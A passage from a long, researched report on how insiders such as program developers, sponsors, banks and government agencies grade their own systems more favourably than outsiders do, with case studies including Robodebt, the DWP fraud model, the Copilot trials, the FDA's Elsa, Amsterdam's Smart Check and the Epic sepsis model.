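Education researchers usually report results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference in average score between students who had a program and students who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites a program in Liberia that raised reading scores by 0.16 standard deviations, or about four more words read per minute. One standard deviation was therefore about 25 words per minute. Overstating this effect by a factor of 1.7 would have given 0.27 standard deviations, or nearly seven more words per minute.

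Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, want evaluations to report raw effects because the same effect size can mean different things on different tests and among different students. But most large trials find small effects on any scale. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, found an average effect of 0.06 across 141 trials that two public-interest funders had commissioned.

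The figure of 1.7 comes from *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), which drew on the What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education collection that helps schools decide which programs to buy. An early version of the work, which the education news outlet The Hechinger Report described in 2019, compared 73 developer studies of reading and math programs with 96 independent ones. A study counted as a developer's if the program's inventor, its distributor or one of their employees took part in it, or if the developer hired someone else to do it.

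In that early version, the effects in developers' studies were 70 percent larger on average. Among the 18 programs with both kinds of study, they were 80 percent larger. In the published version, they were 1.7 times as large within the same program, after controlling for other features of the studies and programs. Researchers call this gap the developer effect.

Comparing studies of the same program addresses one innocent explanation for developers' better results, that developers pay for studies only when their program is unusually good. It can't rule out that developers get better results because they run the program better.

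### Better delivery or biased results?

Criminologists have argued about this question for two decades. A 2005 meta-analysis pooled 300 randomized trials of programs meant to reduce crime by working with individuals. Evaluators who had a great deal of influence over the program reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators. The researchers also reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses, 12 of which had tested for this kind of influence, and 11 of those 12 found larger effects when the evaluator was influential or involved.

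The meta-analysis gave two explanations. The high-fidelity view is that developers know how the program should work and make sure staff deliver it properly, so it really does work better in their trials. The cynical view is that developers' interest in success distorts their results.

Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, argued that nobody could yet reject the cynical view that bias explains why developers find larger benefits than independent evaluators do. He gave four examples of programs whose developers had found benefits that independent trials did not. He also pointed out that if this view is right, estimating a program's true effect requires knowing roughly how large the bias is.

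Better delivery could explain a gap of this size. In 2008, Joseph Durlak and Emily DuPre reviewed more than 500 studies of prevention programs and concluded that well-run programs had effects two to three times as large as badly run ones. One of Eisner's four examples, a school drug program called Project ALERT, offers some support. The independent evaluators first found no effect on substance use, but later found effects on cigarette and marijuana use in groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. That may be a real finding about delivery, but evaluators who search for subgroups after a disappointing result will often find one that did well.

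Another example is hard to reconcile with the high-fidelity view. Independent evaluators of Reconnecting Youth, a group program for teenagers at high risk of drug use, found that it increased harmful behavior, and that the harm grew when staff followed the program more closely. The developers' original study had not assigned teenagers at random, and the refusal rate was much higher for the program group than for the comparison group. The study's good result probably owed more to which teenagers refused to join than to careful delivery.

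A comparison of tests in education gets closer to separating the two explanations. Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) sorted the tests used in Clearinghouse studies by whether the people who made them might have had a stake in the program. According to EdCentral, which summarizes education research, their review covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes. Effects were larger on tests made by people with a possible stake. Some studies used both kinds of test on the same program, and within those studies the gap was between 0.24 and 0.32 standard deviations, at least four times the average effect in the large trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis examined. The quality of delivery can't explain that gap, because both tests measured the same program.

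The gap doesn't prove bias. It can appear even when everyone grades honestly, because a test written for a program may simply cover what the program taught. If a vocabulary course teaches 50 words, it is reasonable to test students on those words, and a national reading exam might include none of them. Wolf and Harbatkin found that the two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things. But schools are responsible for how well children read in general, so a buyer who relies on the developer's test will expect too much of the program. The benefits office had the same problem with a checklist that ignored omissions.

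Researchers have since tried to find out why homemade tests produce larger effects. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, obtained students' answers to individual questions for 54 outcomes from 32 randomized trials. The average effect was about 0.10 on independent tests and 0.24 on tests the trials' researchers had made. On one homemade vocabulary test, the average effect across all the words was about 0.5 standard deviations, but the effect for the word "settle" was more than 3, even though the program had reportedly not taught that word directly.

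Uneven effects like this explained only about 15 percent of the gap between the two kinds of test in Gilbert and Soland's data. In *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, Halpin examines a similar gap, with an effect of 0.30 on researcher-made tests and 0.05 on independent ones. He attributes 68 percent of it to effects on particular questions that would not carry over to another test of the same skill. The two estimates use different methods, and most of Gilbert and Soland's comparisons were between separate studies, so the cause is still unclear.

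Wolf and her colleagues therefore only partly separated the explanations. Comparing studies of the same program showed that developers were not just evaluating better programs, and the later work on tests found a gap that better delivery cannot explain. But the 1.7 figure could still reflect both better delivery and biased choices, and nobody knows in what proportion.

### When developers are the harsher judges

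The developer effect is not universal. A 2012 review of 42 studies of police crime prevention found no link between how involved the evaluator was and how well the program seemed to work. The researchers suggested that a close working relationship may be necessary to run an experiment properly in a police department.

Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, replied to Eisner with a case from their own work in which the developers' evaluations found less benefit than independent ones. They had helped develop restorative justice conferences, in which offenders discuss a crime with the people it affected. They evaluated four trials in Canberra themselves and found an average effect of zero on reconvictions over two years. Independent evaluators analyzed eight other trials, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, and found a reduction of 0.19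 standard deviations.

The comparison is loose. The Canberra conferences replaced prosecution, while many of the other conferences were held in addition to it, and police had more trouble delivering the conferences in Canberra. Sherman and Strang had also thought of themselves as independent evaluators in Canberra, and concede only that other people might classify them as developers. This weakens the case as a counterexample, but it also points to a problem for the whole literature. Their published reports almost never mentioned their changing roles, so someone coding the studies years later could easily have put a study in the wrong group. Random mistakes like this would usually make the measured developer effect too small.

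The British evaluation wasn't fully separate from the developers either. When the government asked Sherman and Strang to comment on a draft, Sherman suggested combining the trials and counting how often people were reconvicted, instead of whether they were reconvicted at all. The evaluator added that analysis and found a statistically significant 27 percent reduction across the seven trials, none of which had been significant alone. Sherman may have had good reasons, but the evaluator's result, which looked better than the developers' own, was based partly on a developer's advice.

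In one respect, though, the developers were more careful about safety than the independent evaluators. They had theoretical reasons to suspect that Aboriginal offenders would react differently, so they analyzed their results separately. Arrests of Aboriginal offenders rose by more than 300 percent after they were assigned to a conference, with no such rise among those who went to court. None of the independent evaluators reported checking whether results differed by race. Insiders sometimes know to look for harm in places that an outsider who has never worked with a program might not think to check.

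Sherman and Strang also argue that independent evaluators can be biased against a program, because a negative finding may attract more attention or because they come to see their job as catching someone out. Their main example is a 1970s experiment in Kansas City, famous for finding that extra police patrols did not reduce crime. Robbery had changed substantially with the amount of patrol, but the experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few for the change to be statistically significant. Almost two decades later, a trial at 110 crime hot spots reached the opposite conclusion.

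Kansas City is a good example of a mistake, but the mistake doesn't require hostility. People often read "no significant effect" as "no effect".

### Studies that stay in a drawer

A third explanation for the developer effect is selective publication. Independent researchers usually have a government or foundation funder that expects a report even if the program fails. A developer who paid for a disappointing study can decide not to release it. Wolf told The Hechinger Report she suspects that developers may "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away", and she and her colleagues found some evidence that developers bury poor results more often than independent researchers do.

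Shelving studies could produce the whole gap even if every study were honest. Suppose a program truly raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and its developer pays for many trials with 400 students each. By chance, the results would vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the developer publishes only the better half, the published average will be about

0.10 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.18,

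because the better half of a bell curve lies, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the middle. Readers would see an effect 80 percent too large, much like the gap that Wolf found within programs, although nobody had tampered with a single trial.

Independent researchers also leave studies unpublished. Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin reviewed 645 education studies in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* and found effects roughly twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents. Selective publication can also widen the gap between two tests in the same study, if researchers publish it because their own test came out well. Even a comparison within one study therefore does not measure only the choice of test.

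Bad results from an organization's internal pilot can go unreported more easily than bad results from a trial. A manager who runs three AI pilots and writes up one has no reason to think of the other two as suppressed evidence. Leaving them out may be harmless if each pilot tested a different system, but reporting only the third is misleading if all three were attempts to make the same system pass.

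### Belief and sponsorship in medicine

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar problem, which can arise even when nobody has a financial stake. They call it researcher allegiance, meaning a researcher's belief that one therapy is better than another. In 1999, Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 comparisons between therapies and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' allegiance and the results, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 2013, Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.26, which is probably the better guide because it draws on far more research.

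Allegiance can also come from evidence. A researcher who has watched a therapy help patients for ten years has good reason to prefer it and to expect it to outperform the alternatives. The correlation therefore reflects some accurate judgment as well as any bias. An AI convert's enthusiasm may also combine accurate judgment and bias.

In medicine, insiders' stake is usually money. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results 27 percent more often and favorable overall conclusions 34 percent more often. If 50 of 100 unsponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

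The sponsored studies did no worse than the others on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who received which treatment. But a sponsor can pass all of those checks and still compare its drug with a weak alternative or emphasize the most flattering outcome. A reviewer who looks only for breaches of good practice would miss both.

The same review is one of the few sources that compare insiders and outsiders on harms. Sponsored studies reported favorable results on harms 37 percent more often, but only four papers had the data, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 36 percent less often to nearly three times as often. This result therefore gives almost no indication of how sponsorship affects safety findings.

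### Two grades for the same thing

Most of these comparisons involve different studies, but at the World Bank, insiders and outsiders judge the same project. When a project ends, the team responsible for it rates the outcome on a six-point scale. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the board instead of management, then reviews the team's report and gives its own rating. The group lowers ratings more often than it raises them.

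Both ratings are of the same finished project, so better delivery cannot explain the difference. But the independent reviewers usually work from the team's own report and have not seen the project. The gap therefore mostly shows how generously teams grade the evidence they present, and would not reflect any problem they left out of the report. Teams also know that a second rating is coming, which may lead them to rate their projects lower than they otherwise would.

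Banks are a closer comparison to AI safety because they estimate the chance of something going wrong. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks can use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital against the loan, so it gains from judging its own loans safe.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks as they moved to this system. The banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. For example, a bank might report that 1.5 percent of a group of borrowers would default in a year when 2 to 2.5 percent did. Loans made under the new system also defaulted more often, even though the models rated them as safer.

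The German banks also charged higher interest on these loans. A lender that believed its low estimate would have had little reason to do so, which suggests that people in the bank knew about the extra risk. The interest rate works somewhat like the sealed forecast that could show whether an AI champion is concealing a risk or is sincerely biased, because the bank loses money if the rate is wrong. This evidence is still indirect, since the staff who set the rates may not have built the models, and the two groups could have honestly disagreed about the risk.

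In the United States, Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, reported lower risk than the other lenders did. Across a portfolio, the difference in estimated default probability could be as large as 1 percentage point. The banks were rating the same borrower, so better delivery or a safer choice of customer cannot explain the difference. Unlike most research on the developer effect, this study also measured how much each insider stood to gain.

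### What carries over to AI safety

Apart from the banking research and a small part of the Cochrane review, these studies measure benefits, while a safety evaluation looks for harms that may be rare. This probably makes the gap larger for AI safety. A developer who wants to show that a reading program works needs a trial big enough to detect the improvement, so a trial that is too small works against the developer. In a safety test, the champion hopes to find no harm, and a test that is too small will usually find none, so the Kansas City error would work in the champion's favor.

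The gap could also be hidden if serious mistakes are rare enough. A champion and an independent evaluator who test a system on the same few hundred cases would then probably both report none, and comparing their results would suggest no bias. Any difference between them would show up earlier, in whether they chose a test that could have found the problem. The Canberra researchers did better than the independent evaluators at choosing such a test.

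Most of the research also concerns developers, while many AI champions work for organizations that bought a system from someone else. An adopter earns nothing when other customers buy the product and has to live with it if it fails, which should make the gap smaller, though less so when the people harmed are outside the organization. But the education studies had comparison groups, and experts had screened them for quality before Wolf's team saw them. An office pilot often has neither safeguard, so a champion has more room to influence the result than the developer of a reading program did. It is hard to say which difference matters more, and the first doesn't apply to AI companies that test their own models. Tests of hospital AI by people other than its developer offer a more direct comparison.

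The high-fidelity explanation also applies to AI. A champion's pilot may go well because she trained the staff herself and answered their questions the same day. Her figures would then be accurate for the pilot but too optimistic for the other 40 offices, where nobody cares as much. An agency deciding whether to expand the system should discount her result whether it reflects better delivery or bias, but the remedies differ. Someone else should do the grading if she graded too kindly. But if she ran the pilot unusually well, a new evaluator watching the same pilot would get the same answer, so the agency needs a trial in an ordinary office.

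These findings don't provide a number for correcting a champion's safety verdict. If the manager at the benefits office reports an error rate of 2 percent, multiplying it by 1.7 to get 3.4 percent would be wrong, because Wolf's figure describes average gains in test scores. The banking result is more relevant because it concerns underestimated risk, but the German banks had thousands of loans and years of recorded defaults that could reveal the error. Few organizations have a comparable record of the harm their AI systems cause.

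## What happened when governments assessed their own systems?

Studies in education and banking show that insiders tend to grade their own work generously. Official records of government systems show that someone inside often finds the problem early. Before Cabinet approved the Robodebt scheme, Australian officials had legal advice against it and figures showing that its method rarely gave the right amount. Britain's welfare department measured disparities between groups in its own fraud model. Both governments reassured the public. Amsterdam also found faults in its own fraud model, but abandoned the model. A sponsor's stake can therefore affect both the evaluation and what officials do afterward, including whom they tell.

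### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated data-matching system that used no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. When the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system usually spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. If that average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department demanded repayment.

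The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13, when she earned nothing. Averaging her pay over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

Compliance staff at the Department of Human Services devised the scheme in 2014, under pressure to review more cases. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they wrote that the law was no barrier, but they had misunderstood the section they relied on. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers, who advised that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services also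 found in 2014 that averaging gave a different debt from a manual calculation in just over 95 percent of cases. Some of those differences may have been small, but officials had warnings about both the law and the accuracy of the method before the plan reached Cabinet.

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, received a brief stating that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that the scheme needed none. The proposal's drafters had removed any mention of averaging and added that the way the department assessed income would not change.

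The promised results hardly changed, however. In the overview of its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023), the Royal Commission noted that the proposal still involved 866,857 reviews, compared with about 20,000 a year under the old manual system. Promised gross savings fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the proposal no longer used averaging, because the department could not reach those savings without it.

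Once the government had put the savings in its May 2015 budget, bad pilot results made little difference. The department ran a pilot with 2,600 recipients, and about 60 percent of them did not respond, far more than the planners had assumed. Not responding led to averaging, so the pilot implied that averaging would be the usual outcome. Staff drafted a brief on these results for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but it did not go to her. The commission could not tell whether she had heard the results orally or whether staff were afraid to give her bad news.

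The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those it had put through the system, had debts based on averaging.

Outside scrutiny did not stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry in January 2017. He had no stake in the scheme, but he depended on the two departments for documents. Social Services then obtained a second legal opinion from an in-house lawyer, who accepted averaging "as a last resort" without citing any law. At first the department gave the Ombudsman only that opinion. When his office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with an explanation that the Royal Commission later found untrue. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules accurately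 captured the law, and ministers used his report to answer their critics.

Human Services also paid the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers for a report on the scheme's problems but never took delivery of it. Tribunal members overturned some individual debts because an average could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and continued the scheme, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. In August 2018, a law firm advised Social Services in a draft opinion that the practice was not permissible, and officials did not have the opinion finalized.

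The government backed down only after two people went to court and the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, roughly A$2,000 each, and canceled A$1.75 billion in debts. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister quoted the commission's estimate that the scheme had cost the government A$565 million more than it saved.

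### What the officials knew

Two official inquiries disagree about how much of this was deliberate. The Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, and it referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not.

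The agency found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either of them for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

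The inquiries differ most clearly over Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he had failed to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared, and so had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that a minister with 51 proposals in one budget submission could reasonably rely on his departments. That fairly describes a minister's workload, but it also means that nobody above the departments was checking the one claim on which the scheme's legality depended.

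Both inquiries accepted that two of the officials who developed the idea honestly believed in it. They saw no difference in principle between the new system and an older practice of averaging as a last resort, after an officer had looked for better evidence. Neither inquiry settled whether they misread the law or whether pressure to produce savings made the convenient reading more attractive.

The agency thought the most likely explanation for Withnell's conduct was that his superior's demands had worn him down until he preferred a quieter life. It also blamed a rushed timetable and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. His case therefore differs from that of an enthusiast protecting a favorite project. An official may conceal a fault in a system he isn't attached to if admitting it would mean more trouble with his boss.

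The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments include in their budget proposals any legal advice on whether legislation is needed. The government says it has done this. If Cabinet had seen the 2014 advice, it would at least have had to ask why the proposal contradicted it.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gives advances to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. In 2024–25 it provided 1.4 million advances to new claimants, worth about £570 each, according to the fairness assessment in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A machine-learning model trained on the outcomes of past requests flags requests with a high risk of fraud, and a member of staff then decides whether to pay. If the model flags an honest applicant, she may have to wait longer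 for money she needs urgently.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sponsors the model, runs it and assesses its fairness. It told Parliament in an annual report that the results of a fairness analysis did "not present any immediate concerns", but it did not publish them. The legal charity Public Law Project complained about this in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

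The charity later used freedom of information law to obtain an analysis that DWP had carried out in February 2024. Computer Weekly reported in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* that the department had found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analyzed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

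The public assurance and the internal finding do not strictly contradict each other. In a very large sample, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. With two groups of 700,000 applicants, referral rates of 5.0 and 5.1 percent would differ significantly by the usual test, although few people would call that discrimination. DWP could reasonably have judged that the disparities were small, or that its safeguards dealt with them. But readers of the annual report did not learn that there were any disparities, so they could not check that judgment.

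The later assessment, for 2024–25, shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure chosen. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP acknowledged that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals, and compared this with how often staff rejected the advance after a referral. The comparison is relevant because a higher referral rate is easier to defend if the referrals are equally accurate.

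It does not settle the question, though. Suppose the model refers 10 percent of non-UK applicants and 5 percent of UK applicants, and staff reject 40 percent of the referred requests in each group. Referrals are then equally accurate for both groups. But 6 percent of all non-UK applicants are checked and then approved, compared with 3 percent of UK applicants. DWP could truthfully report equal accuracy even though honest non-UK applicants were twice as likely to be delayed.

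In its public record of the model, DWP says it retrains the model if a fairness assessment "identifies statistical disparities". Taken literally, that rule would require retraining a system of this size almost every year, so the department presumably has some idea of how large a disparity must be to matter, but it does not seem to have published a limit. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether officials decided what was acceptable before or after they saw the figures.

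Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and under pressure from the committee, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*). The department has withheld other details. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that DWP went to court to try to keep information about the model's data risks secret (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). Some secrecy makes sense, since fraudsters could exploit a list of what the model looks for, but a table of referral rates by age group would be much less useful to them.

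The IMA, the outside watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, has since looked at the nationality question. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reports reviewing published research, asking DWP for assurances and closing the matter in August 2026 without further action. This counts in the department's favor, though less than an outside test of the model would. None of these documents shows why DWP worded its assurance to Parliament as it did.

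### Two evaluations of Microsoft Copilot

Two parts of the British government evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot over the same three months and formed different impressions of it. Copilot is an AI assistant built into office software such as Word and Outlook.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran the trial with 20,000 government employees from October to December 2024 and wrote the main report. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the trial as part of an initiative to "drive" the adoption of AI across the public sector, so GDS had an interest in a favorable result. The trial's headline result was that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

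The GDS figure is the users' own estimate, and people can be bad at this kind of estimate, as the programmers in METR's first trial were. The figure may still be roughly right, since drafting an email is a different job from repairing complicated software, but a survey of users can't show whether it is.

The government presented the findings with more confidence than that. In UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), a minister called the methodology "robust". Microsoft went further and advertised the findings under the label "Independent Evaluation" in *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*. GDS is independent of Microsoft but not of the government's campaign to adopt AI.

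The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licenses in the M365 Copilot trial, and its own monitoring and evaluation team studied the results. About 70 percent of the participants were volunteers, and the team chose the rest at random to make the group more representative. In *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, Thomas and Woolgar (2025) say the study examined both risks and benefits.

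The team also found time savings, which were mostly small and were largest for writing. But according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*, people who used the tool for scheduling or generating images spent longer than they would have without it, sometimes because the output was poor and sometimes because they would not otherwise have taken on the task.

The department found no evidence that the time saved had made people more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either. This doesn't contradict the GDS result, because someone could save 26 minutes and spend them on work that is hard to measure, or on a longer break. Colleagues might also fail to notice a real gain of that size.

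Both evaluations were weaker at measuring errors. GDS noted that Copilot had limitations with complex, nuanced or data-heavy work, but its main measure was time. The Department for Business and Trade asked users whether they had spotted hallucinations, false statements that an AI presents as fact. About 22 percent said they had, and 43 percent said they had not. Neither percentage is an error rate, because users can report only the mistakes they notice, and some may have checked very little. To measure errors, someone would have to compare a sample of Copilot's output with the original documents.

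The less flattering evaluation also came from insiders, a team of the department's own digital staff. The team had no obvious reason to be harsher than GDS, and it studied the same kind of users. But it also asked whether the saved minutes led to anything, which accounts for most of the difference between the two reports.

### The FDA's Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. In the FDA announcement, Commissioner Marty Makary said the launch was "ahead of schedule and under budget". Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, called it the dawn of the AI era at the FDA. US federal policy makes chief AI officers responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* quotes an internal slide praising Elsa for costing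 only $12,000 in its first four weeks.

The first public evidence about Elsa's accuracy came from staff talking to reporters. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees thought Elsa was accurate and helpful, while others said it gave wrong answers.

In July, three current or former FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable" (Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). A reviewer might rely on an invented reference when judging whether a drug is safe.

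The agency's leaders gave inconsistent accounts. RAPS's trade publication covered one claim under the headline *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate*. After the staff complaints, Walsh acknowledged that Elsa was no different from other large language models in this respect, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Makary had said that Elsa would revolutionize drug and device approval, but then said that most staff used it for organizing work, such as finding studies and summarizing meetings (NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*). Finding studies is one of the tasks for which invented references are most dangerous.

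Makary also said he had not heard the staff's concerns. That may well be true, since employees can be reluctant to bring bad news to someone who has just announced a success. No public evidence shows that he or Walsh knew about the invented studies when they launched the tool.

The staff accounts have limits too. Three people in an agency of thousands cannot show how often Elsa's answers are made up, and staff with complaints are more likely than satisfied users to talk to a reporter. Both groups could be right if they used Elsa for different tasks.

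The FDA has since released several new versions of Elsa. When it launched Elsa 4.0, it began connecting the tool to its internal data, so that staff no longer had to upload documents by hand for each question. This could reduce errors, because the system can work from the relevant file. But the FDA does not appear to have published an error rate for any version. The FDA requires drug companies to measure harm before it approves their products. Staff could run an equivalent test on Elsa with little effort by looking up a few hundred of the references it produced and counting how many exist.

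### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department built Smart Check, a machine-learning model, to pick out benefit applications that needed further investigation. Before the pilot, the city wrote in a public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including nationality and country of birth, and that it could choose cases for investigation better than a staff member could. In the same entry, the city promised to determine after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam.

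The city had reason to be confident. An early version of its model had wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data until the difference shrank. But in a pilot with real applicants, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city abandoned the project after finding that the model was still not fair and effective, according to an investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund site by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

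Testing for bias on old data can also miss problems that appear in use. The developers had removed a disparity from the records they trained the model on, but a different one appeared when the pilot ran the model on new applicants. If the city had skipped the pilot, it could have launched the model and claimed, sincerely and with good documentation, that the model was fair.

Many sponsors never test their systems for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam officials said they had never tested whether their model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

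### Why Amsterdam could stop

Amsterdam's officials had spent years on Smart Check and had praised it publicly, so they had a stake in its success. They differed from the other sponsors in what they had promised and in who could see the results.

| System | Who had a stake | What the sponsor fixed beforehand | Who could see the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Human Services, which had promised savings | A savings target, with no known pass mark for the pilot | Officials; the Ombudsman saw part |
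| Benefit advances model | DWP, which runs the model and bears fraud losses | Retraining for "disparities", with no published limit | Officials at first, then the public in part |
| Copilot | GDS, which promotes AI adoption; Business and Trade's digital staff to a lesser degree | Questions to study, with no known pass mark | The public, through both reports |
| Elsa | FDA leaders who had announced a success | No published standard for accuracy | Staff, and the public through the press |
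| Smart Check | The city's welfare department, which built it | A decision after the pilot, based on a comparison with existing practice | The public and reporters |

Human Services had promised a sum of money that it could reach only by using the method its critics objected to. Amsterdam had promised a decision, and its staff were already choosing which applications to investigate, so the city could drop the model and carry on as before. Its officials were therefore closer to what Campbell called experimental administrators than to trapped ones. Abandoning Smart Check was embarrassing and wasted several years of work, but it did not leave a A$1.1 billion shortfall in a national budget.

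Concealment would also have been difficult. According to Lighthouse Reports, when a reporter requested the code and documents in 2023, the city immediately handed over everything and invited the reporters to a meeting. The pilot had not started, and officials believed they had built a fair system. By the time they learned otherwise, outsiders already had the material to check any later claims. By contrast, outsiders could not look up the tribunal decisions against Robodebt, because the tribunal did not publish them.

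Amsterdam also had political reasons to cancel a biased model. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI to detect welfare fraud*, biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Dutch welfare system, and Amsterdam set out to avoid a repeat. After that history, the city could expect a scandal if it launched a biased model and some credit if it canceled it. Australian ministers had the opposite incentive because they were campaigning against welfare cheating and wanted the savings.

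One case can't show which of these conditions mattered most, or whether the city would have stopped if the results had been merely disappointing. Openness alone was not enough elsewhere, since the British government published both Copilot reports and the more favorable one still supplied the headline. But Amsterdam's timing is instructive because the city opened its files and promised to base its decision on the results while it still expected them to be good, when a champion has the least reason to refuse.

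## What happened when companies and hospitals assessed systems they had adopted?

Reporters could check Amsterdam's claims about its fraud model because the city had given them the code. Outsiders have also been able to check some claims about AI in hospitals and on public roads. They found that a widely used model for predicting sepsis did much worse than it had in its developer's tests, partly because they defined sepsis differently. Researchers measured smaller time savings from AI tools that write medical notes when they added a comparison group. But an outside study of Waymo's driverless cars largely agreed with the company's figures, even though Waymo has a stake in them.

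### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

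Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

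Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested the model on 27,697 patients over about ten months in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, which *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* calls "substantially worse" than Epic's figure. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalizations. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent, and sent alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalizations. That is about 6,900 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis, so roughly seven in eight of the hospitalizations with alerts did not involve sepsis.

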